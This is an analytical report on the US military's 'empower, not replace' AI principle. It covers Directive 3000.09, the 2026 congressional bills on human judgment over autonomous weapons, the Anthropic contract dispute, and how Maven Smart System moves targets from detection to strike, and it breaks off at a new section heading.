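# The "Empower, Not Replace" Principle for AI and Servicemembers: Meaning, Limits and Tests in Practice

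## What the principle says and what it commits a force to

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks common to large organisations, such as predicting when an engine part will fail, and for military tasks, such as finding a target and planning a strike on it. Many have publicly promised that AI will empower, or augment, the people who serve and will not replace them. This promise is the "empower, not replace" principle. The best-known wording of the principle is American, and the United States has published more than any other country about how its forces apply it.

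The principle is hard to interpret mainly because "replace" can mean that a machine takes over a chore, a job, a decision or a soldier's place under fire. A force can replace people in one of these senses and truthfully deny doing so in the others.

### The sentence and its setting

The wording comes from the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. In the preface to its *Summary of the 2018 Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Department calls the women and men of the armed forces its "enduring source of strength" and commits to using AI "to empower, not replace, those who serve". The full strategy, which then deputy secretary Patrick Shanahan approved in June 2018, is classified. The Department issued the public summary in February 2019, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of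 artificial intelligence* (2019).

The message was also meant to persuade academics and Silicon Valley firms to help arm the military, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence*. The Department also seemed to be answering both critics who thought it careless about AI in weapons and critics who thought it too timid. The phrase made a headline the same day, in The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Military to Use AI to Empower not Replace Warriors* (2019).

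The body of the summary is more specific than the preface. The Department would give priority to systems that relieve its personnel of tedious cognitive or physical tasks, so they could focus on "higher-level reasoning and judgment", where the Department considered the human role still critical. Software might generate options for a commander, who would choose among them. In other cases, people would supervise automated work they used to do by hand. The Department also expected less risk to forces in the field and lower operating costs. For weapons, it cited its existing Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

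The Department promised its workforce training, career progression and the knowledge "to adapt to new roles in the future", but it made no commitment about how many roles there would be. In a passage on moving prototypes into use, it also conceded that new technology changes the nature of complex work and brings new forms of brittleness and error, even where it improves the work in other respects.

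### Four kinds of replacement

The preface cannot mean that machines will replace nothing, because the rest of the document shows that the Department wanted to hand tedious tasks to software and to send machines where soldiers would otherwise have gone. Both are replacement in an ordinary sense.

"Replace" can have four meanings here. A machine replaces a task when it does work a person used to do. It replaces a post when the force then needs fewer people and abolishes the position. It replaces a decision when it decides something a person used to decide. It takes a person's place in danger when it goes where that person would have been shot at. This is a working distinction, not any ministry's official one, but without it most arguments about the principle make no progress.

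In an invented example, ten analysts at an air base search drone images for rocket launchers. Each can study 50 images an hour, so together they can study 500. The force then installs a tool that discards 400 of every 500 images as empty and passes on the other 100. Two analysts working at the old pace can study those in an hour, so they now do the work of ten. An officer still reads their findings and decides whether to strike.

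The machine has taken over the first search and, by any reasonable standard, empowered two analysts, but eight posts have gone. Humans still decide whether to strike, and nobody's exposure to danger has changed, because the analysts were never near the front. A spokesman for this imaginary force could truthfully say that AI empowers its analysts and that a human makes every strike decision, though the other eight analysts might describe the change differently. The phrase "those who serve" fits the case fairly well if the force retrains those eight for other work, because it has then replaced their posts but kept the people, and poorly if it discharges them.

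The decision is also less safe than it looks. Suppose the commander doubles the flow to 1,000 images an hour. The two analysts now receive 200 flagged images between them and have 36 seconds for each, down from 72. No person looks at the 800 images the tool discards, so if one of them shows a launcher, the officer is never asked about it. The rule that a human decides is still in place, but the officer has less left to decide and her analysts can't inform her as well.

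The four kinds can also occur in other combinations. A driver who steers a supply truck by remote control from a shelter keeps her post and most of her task, and is removed only from the danger of being in the truck. An air-defence gun in automatic mode can pick and hit incoming rockets by itself while a full crew stands by to reload it, so the machine makes the decision but no post is lost.

### In the loop and on the loop

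Military writers usually describe the human share in a decision as being "in the loop" or "on the loop". With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. The difference matters when a tired or busy supervisor isn't paying attention, because the first system waits for her approval while the second proceeds.

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the US Army's networks, is deciding where to put its people as it builds a workforce of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little prompting. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described the work at an Army conference on 12 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command began in April with a handful of roles, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst,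 and has since mapped an entire Cyber Protection Team in agents. Human staff check the agents' output daily and retrain them when necessary.

Eubank presented all this as a way to strengthen his workforce, not replace it. He said that every piece of work currently has a human in the loop, and that his headquarters reviews, daily and weekly, what the agents may do alone. That safeguard exists now but is, by his own account, provisional. Tasks have already moved to the software, and the human job is shifting from analysing networks towards inspecting the software that analyses them. Some decisions will follow as the agents prove reliable. Mapping a whole team in software also identifies the positions that the software might one day fill, although Eubank expects people to remain essential for managing and evaluating the agents.

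When a force reports "a human in the loop," this shows that a person has a role in the procedure, but not whether she can exercise judgment in that role. Decision-support software, which sorts information or recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person, has a human in the loop by definition. The analysts with 36 seconds per image are in the loop in this sense.

### What later statements promise

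On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, issued a six-page memorandum setting out a new AI strategy, under which the Department of War (2026) aims to become an "AI-first" warfighting force. One project is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Another project gives three million civilian and military personnel access to commercial AI models. This empowers them in a sense, but the unclassified text contains no promise to augment people or to refrain from replacing them.

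It emphasizes speed. Hegseth tells his commanders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He orders measures of how fast the Department deploys AI, how often people use it and how it affects missions, but none of how well people judge its output. He also wants staff to ask what each workflow would look like if today's AI had existed when it was first designed, and then to rebuild it that way. This departs further from 2018 than the missing phrase does, because redesigning a process from scratch reopens the question of whether it needs the person at all, whereas offloading a tedious task keeps her in the process and improves her day.

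Hegseth neither mentions nor withdraws the 2018 sentence in the memorandum, but he does instruct the Department's AI office to align all existing AI policy guidance with his directives. An official who cited the old preface to slow a deployment would therefore have a weak case.

The Department of the Air Force (2026), which covers the Air Force and the Space Force, cleared its own strategy for publication on 17 April. The strategy keeps part of the promise. The department wants "human-machine teaming that augments warfighter decision-making" and expects back-office automation to free people for more valuable work. On the next page, it describes threats "too fast, too numerous, and too complex for human operators to manage alone".

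Those two statements are compatible as long as the emphasis is on "alone". If the problem is the volume of threats, software can sort them and a person can still decide about each one that matters. If the problem is speed, a person who cannot react in time cannot approve in time either, so the force has to let the system act unless someone stops it, or let it act within limits that someone set beforehand. The system then makes the individual decisions under a rule that a human controls. One can still say this augments a commander's reach, but it hardly augments an operator's decision-making.

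Under the strategy, every AI initiative in the department must align with three guiding principles, which cover lawful use free of vendors' restrictions, fast and iterative development, and sound data and security. None of them is about augmenting people. The department has also redirected its data and AI board from managing risk to "aggressive barrier removal".

The Marine Corps stays closest to the 2018 wording, saying that AI is there to "augment, not replace, Marines". Outside the United States, the emphasis is on responsibility and control. NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021, including clear human responsibility. Singapore's defence ministry announced the same year that its AI would be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. In 2022 the British Ministry of Defence made human-machine teaming its default approach, for ethical and legal reasons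 and because it expected better results from the combination. China, in a paper for United Nations weapons talks in December 2021, urged states to keep weapon systems under human control. None of these statements includes a promise about servicemembers' posts.

Vice President JD Vance made a moral case for the principle in a speech to the graduating class of the US Air Force Academy on 28 May 2026. Military Times reported that he asked the new officers to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers in war, and said that humans, not machines, must make decisions over life and death. He endorsed the view, which he linked to a recent encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, that people cannot outsource their most important moral decisions to digital technology. He also mentioned graduates elsewhere who had booed corporate leaders for praising AI, and called Americans' worries about the labour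 market understandable. Although he defended the officers' role in making decisions, he did not say that their jobs would be protected.

Most of these statements are declarations rather than orders. An order binds the people below the person who gives it, while a declaration tells the public what an institution intends, and the penalty for departing from it is embarrassment. The 2018 sentence and the Marine Corps' phrase are declarations, as are the foreign statements, which are policies that the governments concerned can revise. Vance gave a speech, and a vice president has no place in the military chain of command. The Air Force document is somewhere between a declaration and an order. It calls itself a strategic vision and guiding framework and leaves the details to a later plan, but it attaches the word "must" to its three principles.

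Hegseth's memorandum is an order that repeatedly uses the words "I direct" and sets deadlines in days. The Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* is also an order, and requires every active-duty and reserve Marine, officer or enlisted, to finish an introductory AI course by 31 December 2026. But the phrase "augment, not replace" creates no rule against an officer installing software that eliminates half the jobs in an office. Any binding protection for people applies to decisions about the use of force and comes from Directive 3000.09.

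### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). In it he tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, reports, websites and policy documents. Older documents may stay as they are. The full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

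The armed services complied within weeks. *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) reported on 23 October that the Navy was among the first to require the new term. A Marine Corps message of the same date also required it. On 13 November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, according to *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The office now refers to an "SI-First" military, where Hegseth wrote "AI-first".

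Researchers in the AI industry already used "super intelligence" to mean a system smarter and more capable than humans at every skill, as The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* explains. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported in November that some experts find the official usage more aspirational than accurate.

The confusion matters for the principle because, if machines really outdid people at every skill, the Department's 2018 reason for keeping people, that their reasoning and judgment remain critical, would no longer hold. But Trump's order defines SI as whatever the existing statute calls artificial intelligence, so it makes no such claim in law. That definition stands at least until Congress or the President adopts a new one, which the President's science adviser has 60 days to propose. The Marine Corps message, as The Vanguard USA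 relays it, leaves the rules on responsible use unchanged. The systems are the same ones the forces had the week before, and "AI" remains the clearer word for them.

### The reasons for the promise

These statements rest on four reasons, which protect different things. One reason may allow a force to do something that another forbids.

Vance's reason for the principle is responsibility. Someone must answer for a killing, and a machine cannot feel its weight or stand trial for it. That responsibility is real only if an identifiable person had the authority to decide, knew what she was approving and could have refused. This reason justifies keeping humans in decisions about force, but in very little else. A force could satisfy it with one officer and no staff, provided that she could make the judgments herself.

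In 2018 the Department based the principle on judgment, arguing that people reason better than machines about the hard parts of a job and that machines should therefore do the rest. This is a factual claim, and machines' abilities are changing fast, so a force that relies on it has to keep testing it. The force also has to make sure that the time saved goes to judgment. In the invented example, it went to more images. Finally, the force needs people who have acquired judgment, often by doing the tedious work that the machine has just taken over. This raises the worry about deskilling, which is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work.

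The Air Force's main reason for the principle is effectiveness, the claim that humans and machines fight better together than either would separately. That may well be true for many tasks, but showing it requires comparing people alone, the machine alone, and the two combined. A force gives up no effectiveness by keeping the principle when the combination performs best, but if the machine performs best alone, effectiveness becomes an argument for replacement. A force that had no other reason for its promise would then have no reason to keep it. Effectiveness is probably the weakest of the four foundations, though commanders accept it most readily.

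Servicemembers' trust is the hardest to earn. People who suspect that they are training their replacements have little motive to report a tool's faults or to teach it what they know. The Department's language about strength, training and career progression addresses that suspicion, but allaying it would take a commitment about posts, or at least about what happens to the people in them, and the American statements contain none. Trust can also require replacing people in dangerous tasks. Soldiers have good grounds to expect a force to spare them avoidable risk, and keeping an infantryman in a minefield to avoid "replacing" him would misread the principle.

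### Five questions for any system

Whether a force keeps the promise is a matter of what happens around a particular system. Five questions bring that out.

1. Who did the work before the system arrived, and who does it now? A useful answer names tasks and not job titles. An analyst in Army Cyber Command who once read network traffic and now grades an agent's reading of it has the same post and different work.

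2. Do the humans have the time and information to judge? Items per person per hour is a crude figure and a telling one. Information means access to something besides the recommendation, such as the original image or a second source. Critics at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outrun people's ability to authenticate what it produces, as Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported.

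3. Can they refuse, and do they? Authority to refuse is usually easy to find on paper. The record of refusals is harder to get and harder to read. A unit that never rejects a recommendation may have an excellent machine, or it may suffer from automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when one's own evidence should have led to a different answer. Only cases in which the machine was wrong can tell the two apart.

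4. Could they do the work without the system? Networks fail and enemies jam them. The Department of the Air Force asks for robust fallback mechanisms in its AI systems, but people can serve as the fallback only if they have kept in practice. Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, warn of "cognitive offloading", the delegation of mental effort to AI in ways that reduce thinking and learning, and consider it perhaps more consequential than the better-known problem of false output.

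5. Did the force remove posts or risks? The two need separate counts, since losing a post is ordinarily a cost to the person who held it and losing a risk is ordinarily a gain. Budgets and staffing tables are better evidence about posts than speeches are. For risks, the count has to include anyone to whom the danger has moved, whether the crew that recovers a broken robot or the civilians near a target that nobody had time to check.

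## Writing human judgment into United States policy and law

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Department of Defense's rule on how far a weapon may act without a person. The Department issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. In 2026 the President ordered a rewrite, senators tried to turn much of the directive into statute, and the Department took action against an AI company that insisted on keeping its own limits.

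### What the directive requires

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that steers itself to a ship the pilot has picked out is semi-autonomous. A drone that circles over a district and dives on any enemy radar that switches on is autonomous, even if a supervisor watches it and can call it off.

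The design of both kinds of weapon must leave the people who command and operate them room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not require a human to approve every strike, though people often read it that way, and it prohibits no class of weapon. In a 2018 paper for United Nations weapons talks, American diplomats called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. They held that people can exercise judgment in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. By that reasoning, a ship's captain who switches a gun to automatic because missiles are approaching has exercised judgment over the use of force, even though the gun will pick its own targets.

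The other requirements are more concrete. A weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get further input from an operator. Operators need controls they can understand and a clear way to switch the system off. The Department has to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it.

Autonomous weapons also go through two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the project. Before the weapon reaches units, a second review takes place, in which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment and that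 lawyers have examined it. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior reviews, but not the legal one, for urgent military need.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as they do not select people as targets. The standard example is an air-defence gun in automatic mode. Similar exemptions cover the defence of uncrewed vehicles and the use of non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The Department accepted long ago that a machine may take over individual firing decisions when a human is too slow, and its procedure makes such weapons easier to approve. The judgment standard still applies to the exempt weapons, but no senior official has to confirm that they meet it.

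The directive governs weapons, so a program that ranks targets and passes the list to an officer needs no senior review under it, even if the officer has only seconds to consider each name. It also exempts unarmed vehicles, mines and cyberspace operations, and it does not address servicemembers' jobs.

The directive is also easy to change. In a 3 June letter to the armed services committees, co-signed by two allied groups, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complained that the Department has never defined "appropriate levels of human judgment" and can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Two days later President Trump signed a memorandum that tasks the Department with rewriting it, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The memorandum's general aim was to speed up the adoption of AI by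 the military and the national security agencies, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026).

The Department appears not to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the 2023 text still applies. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The services have already begun to buy weapons that the new directive will cover. On 30 September Hegseth ordered a path to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A day later the acting Army secretary directed the faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, artillery and breaching systems by fiscal year 2028.

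### Judgment or control

Many governments and campaigners prefer a different standard, meaningful human control. The phrase became common in the United Nations debate after 2013, and for some years people used it without saying what made control meaningful. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

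They call one condition tracking, which means that the system has to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander launches a radar-hunting drone, and the enemy has parked a radar beside a hospital. She would treat the hospital as a reason to hold back, but if the drone cannot detect hospitals, it attacks anyway. Its behaviour then does not follow her reasons, although she launched it willingly and it worked as designed.

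The other condition, tracing, requires that, for whatever the system does, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does. A supervisor who has a stop button but does not know when the drone tends to go wrong does not meet this condition.

Neither condition requires a human in the loop. A weapon that attacks without human approval could satisfy both, and requiring approval would not guarantee that a weapon satisfies either. The dispute with Washington is therefore mainly about whether the Department can set the standard for its own weapons, rather than whether someone must approve each shot. Under the directive, the Department decides what level of judgment is appropriate for its own weapon, whereas under the two conditions a weapon can be unacceptable whatever its owner thinks.

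American diplomats objected to "control" in the same 2018 paper. They argued that an operator might control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment if she approves its recommendations by reflex. They also argued that a munition that guides itself may carry out a commander's intention more accurately than one a person steers by hand. Both points are correct, and they defeat any version of the standard that only requires a person to operate the weapon. They are much weaker against the philosophers' version, because an operator who approves by reflex and doesn't understand the machine also fails the tracing condition. The example is also awkward for the Department. By its own reasoning this operator isn't exercising judgment, yet she is most likely to be working in an office with targeting software, where the directive does not apply.

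The United States kept to its position at talks in Geneva in November 2026, proposing five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that relays press reports. The countries present agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years, after some refused the word "negotiate". Any tighter standard for American forces in the near future would therefore have to come from Congress.

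### The Senate's version

The Senate Armed Services Committee put its rules into the draft National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the yearly law that sets defence policy. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reported that the committee approved the draft 18 to 9. The relevant part, which the Republican majority accepted into the base text, largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that this part also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force.

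As Liang described it, the draft repeats the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of judgment and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". For that purpose, it requires that operators be able to supervise the system and to intervene or end an attack. The system must also have a fail-safe that returns control to a person, give that person enough monitoring data to follow what is happening, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

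This improves on an undefined phrase because an inspector can check whether a log or an override exists, though its existence does not show that a person has time to use it. The manual fail-safe also works only if the operator can still do the job by hand, and the committee seems to have noticed this problem. A separate section, from a bill by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would require the Department to assess how AI affects the retention of essential warfighting skills, but not to maintain those skills.

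The committee's draft would also turn the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. The Department's operational test office would have to make sure that systems work as expected against adaptive enemies, although the Department's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funds by two-thirds.

The draft's one absolute ban would prevent the Department from using AI or autonomy for any decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon. The ban does not cover choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to include in her own bill. A person would have to give the order, but software could still draw up the list of targets.

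The committee wrote all this in a bill that largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. A force can use many autonomous weapons and supervise each of them well, but supervision takes money and attention. An institution told to maximize use will have a motive to decide that a low level of judgment is appropriate, and the draft leaves "appropriate" as open to interpretation as the directive did.

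The House bill tells the Department to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but it gives less detail and defers more to the Department. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interprets both chambers' bills as an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy. On autonomous weapons, however, only the Senate bill does much to check that power.

### Stricter terms in the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act

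On 8 June, Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced a separate and stricter bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026). It keeps the directive's structure, with the same reviewing officials and nearly the same exemptions, but tightens it at several points.

The bill's scope is limited to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". (A course of action is a proposed plan for meeting a military task.) Decision-support software ranks and recommends options, so the bill comes closer to covering it than the directive does. Still, the software has to belong to a weapon system. A targeting program that sends its results to many different units might fall outside the bill, and its owner would have good reason to argue that it does.

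Another provision of the bill would require the Department to name a "designated commander" for each engagement or class of engagements, who is accountable however much the AI contributed and who exercises ultimate discretion, judgment and control. This answers the worry that nobody will stand trial for what a machine did. But the bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. Read literally, this could be a general who is far from the fighting and responsible for hundreds of weapons. She could hardly judge single attacks, so she would approve classes of them and be accountable for strikes she knew less about than the operator did.

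The strictest limit in Schiff's bill is a clause on lost communications. If an uncrewed weapon loses its link, it may not select and engage any target that an authorized operator hasn't already selected. This would prevent a machine from taking over the decision when forces most want it to, because a drone that can find targets by itself is most useful when the enemy is jamming its radio. The military disadvantage would be considerable. Opponents could fairly say that the clause gives enemies more reason to jam, while supporters could answer that nobody can stop a weapon that is out of contact.

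The exemptions are narrower too. A supervised defensive weapon would lose its exemption if it fires into a zone with dense population or essential civilian infrastructure, and the Department would then have to certify that the weapon can tell military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings. A material change to a weapon's algorithms, missions or expected targets would require a new review, so a product that its makers retrain regularly could need many reviews.

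The bill would also require records of what human operators did, along with the machine's data and logic. With those records, an investigator could compare operators' refusals with the machine's errors. No item on the Senate committee's list, as Liang reported it, plainly covers what operators did.

Its provision on time is weaker because tests only "may include" checks on whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject or challenge a recommendation. Had the word been "shall", this would have been the most useful sentence in any of the bills, because it distinguishes making a decision from merely clicking to approve one. The three groups behind the June letter, including ARI, asked at minimum for an operator to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment", which neither the directive nor the two Senate texts require.

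### A definition of "complements rather than replaces"

The bill text closest to the 2018 promise concerns lawyers and contract officers. In June, Representative Kevin Mullin of California offered the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would require the Secretary to brief Congress by 1 March 2027 on plans for "human-in-the-loop augmented intelligence" in the Department's legal and acquisition work. The briefing would have to cover the Judge Advocate General's Corps, the military's lawyers, and explain how the Department will preserve attorneys' judgment in all phases of legal work.

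Mullin defined the capability as AI that requires human review, judgment and approval "at each material decision point", such that it "complements rather than replaces human expertise". Under this definition, human approval makes the AI a complement. A contracts office could therefore use a drafting program to cut its lawyers from ten to two, as the imaginary air base did with its analysts, and the program would still seem to meet the definition as long as the two approved every material clause.

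The amendment also asks for an estimate of time and cost savings. Some savings could come from shorter waits or fewer errors, but most of an office's costs are for staff, so a large figure would suggest fewer jobs. Even if the House adopted it, the amendment would only require the Department to describe its plans.

### Where the act stands

The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate did not pass its version over the summer. A vote on 14 July to begin debate failed, 50 to 46, with Democrats opposed. The dispute had little to do with AI, and the Democratic leader cited military action involving Iran and the size of the budget.

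In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a compromise version of the act, as Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) noted. Democrats had just won control of both chambers, starting in January. Negotiators were working on a joint text when the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee discussed its contents in Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. After a 3 December Department memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the act's support for the command was in doubt.

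In early December, none of these provisions was law. Both bills contain a system for reporting AI incidents, and provisions in both bills usually have the best chance of surviving. The requirements on human judgment are at greater risk because the House would let the Department decide their content. If the current Congress ends in January without an act, the bills lapse and the new majority starts again.

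### The dispute with Anthropic

While Congress debated, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to limit the Department's use of them by contract. Hegseth's strategy memorandum of 9 January had told the Department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Department responded with what Liang called unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology firm. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whom an adversary might use for sabotage, and the President told federal agencies to stop using its products.

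Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on weapons in a public statement in February, arguing that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He allowed that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence. Department officials replied that they did not intend to use the models for either purpose, but they objected to the principle that a company could decide which lawful military operations its product may support.

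The Department has a strong point about authority. Voters can remove a government, and Congress can question a secretary, but neither has much control over a firm's terms of service. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether her software will work. The Department's assurance about the law is less convincing. Federal law does not clearly stop an AI-enabled weapon from selecting and attacking a person without real human control, as ARI and its allies told Congress. The directive is a policy, so the Department can amend it. "Any lawful use" therefore excludes very little in this area. Anthropic's clause was open to the objection that a private company wrote it, but it was the one limit that the Department could not change by itself.

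OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached an agreement with the Department at the end of February. The agreement allows the Department to use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract holds the Department to the policies in force at signing, so a later, looser directive would not weaken this clause. But the 2023 directive requires human judgment at an appropriate level and seldom requires human control of a particular attack, so the clause may rarely apply.

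Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March, a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction against the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while reviewing it. The cases concern whether the government could lawfully penalize the company. Even if Anthropic wins completely, the Department could still buy from a supplier that sets fewer conditions.

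### What the rules leave open

Most of these instruments protect human decisions only in part. The Senate's nuclear clause would reserve one decision entirely for people. Schiff's clause on lost communications would reserve decisions about new targets for people whenever the link fails. Anthropic's contract term kept decisions with people for every use of its own models in fully autonomous weapons, as long as the Department accepted the term. In other cases, a machine may choose individual targets if officials have reviewed or exempted the weapon and someone exercised judgment earlier.

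None of the rules would stop a machine from taking over a task or keep a soldier in danger just to preserve her role. The exemptions for defensive weapons make it easier to use machines to defend soldiers against incoming fire.

Congress can protect jobs directly when it chooses to. The table of contents of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's defence act as it went to the full Senate, lists a ban on reducing personnel at the agencies that review service records and another on unjustified job cuts at public shipyards. The headings of the AI sections list policies, assessments and requirements for human oversight, but no comparable ban.

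Automation does come up in a section on staffing at the military's space launch sites. The Secretary of the Air Force would have to report whether the sites have enough military positions for the launches planned through fiscal year 2032. The report would also have to state how far the sites have already introduced automation and what "residual workforce gaps" remain after it. The committee treats automation in this section as one way to do work for which the force lacks people, and asks how many posts the force still needs.

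## Maven Smart System and the 2026 strikes on Iran

Maven Smart System, the software at the centre of the 2026 air campaign against Iran, is a decision-support program that gathers intelligence, proposes targets and suggests what to strike them with. It is not a weapon, and the American rules on human judgment apply mainly to weapons. The campaign, which the Trump administration named Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February. In the first 24 hours, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The places they hit that day included a primary school.

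The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have computers search drone footage that its analysts had no time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. "Maven" still refers to the whole programme, while Maven Smart System is the platform where military staff use its results. The platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims the number doubles every six months, and CSIS infers from this that there are now about 80,000.

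### How a target moves through Maven

1. Data in. The platform puts satellite and drone images, radar returns, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources in 2024. Staff used to move this material by hand between eight or nine systems, and some of them worked from printouts.

2. Detection. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. An analyst then checks the label.

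3. Nomination. The object joins a list of possible targets, along with facilities that intelligence staff recorded earlier. The software can propose up to 1,000 targets an hour, according to a description that Delaporte (2026), in *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator*, quotes from the defence writer Alex Hollings. Staff decide which ones serve the aims of the operation.

4. Pairing. An algorithm ranks the aircraft, missiles or guns that could make the strike. A user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, and picks one.

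5. Approval. The platform carries the request up the chain of command, where lawyers and commanders review it and someone orders the strike. It can also send the order on to the firing unit. The Army first tested such a link to a rocket launcher in 2020.

6. Assessment. Drones and satellites show the result. Analysts judge the damage, and the target may go back on the list.

A person therefore takes part in every step after the data arrive, but does not examine everything on the list equally closely. The analyst sees a truck that the software boxes in today's drone video, but if a building is on the list because someone classified it as a barracks ten years ago, nobody sees it unless she looks for a recent picture.

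The Department began adding language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in 2024. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven included Anthropic's Claude from late that year. Commanders can use it to list targets such as radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the software can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, said language models can also find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. An anonymous official at the same agency estimated that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain in speed, but these estimates don't cover accuracy.

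Computer vision took over the tedious work of searching imagery. Language models extended the software's role to ranking targets by importance and working out an enemy's intentions, which are much closer to the "higher-level reasoning and judgment" that the Department wanted to leave to people in 2018. An officer can still reject the model's draft, but now often starts from it.

### Twenty people and two thousand

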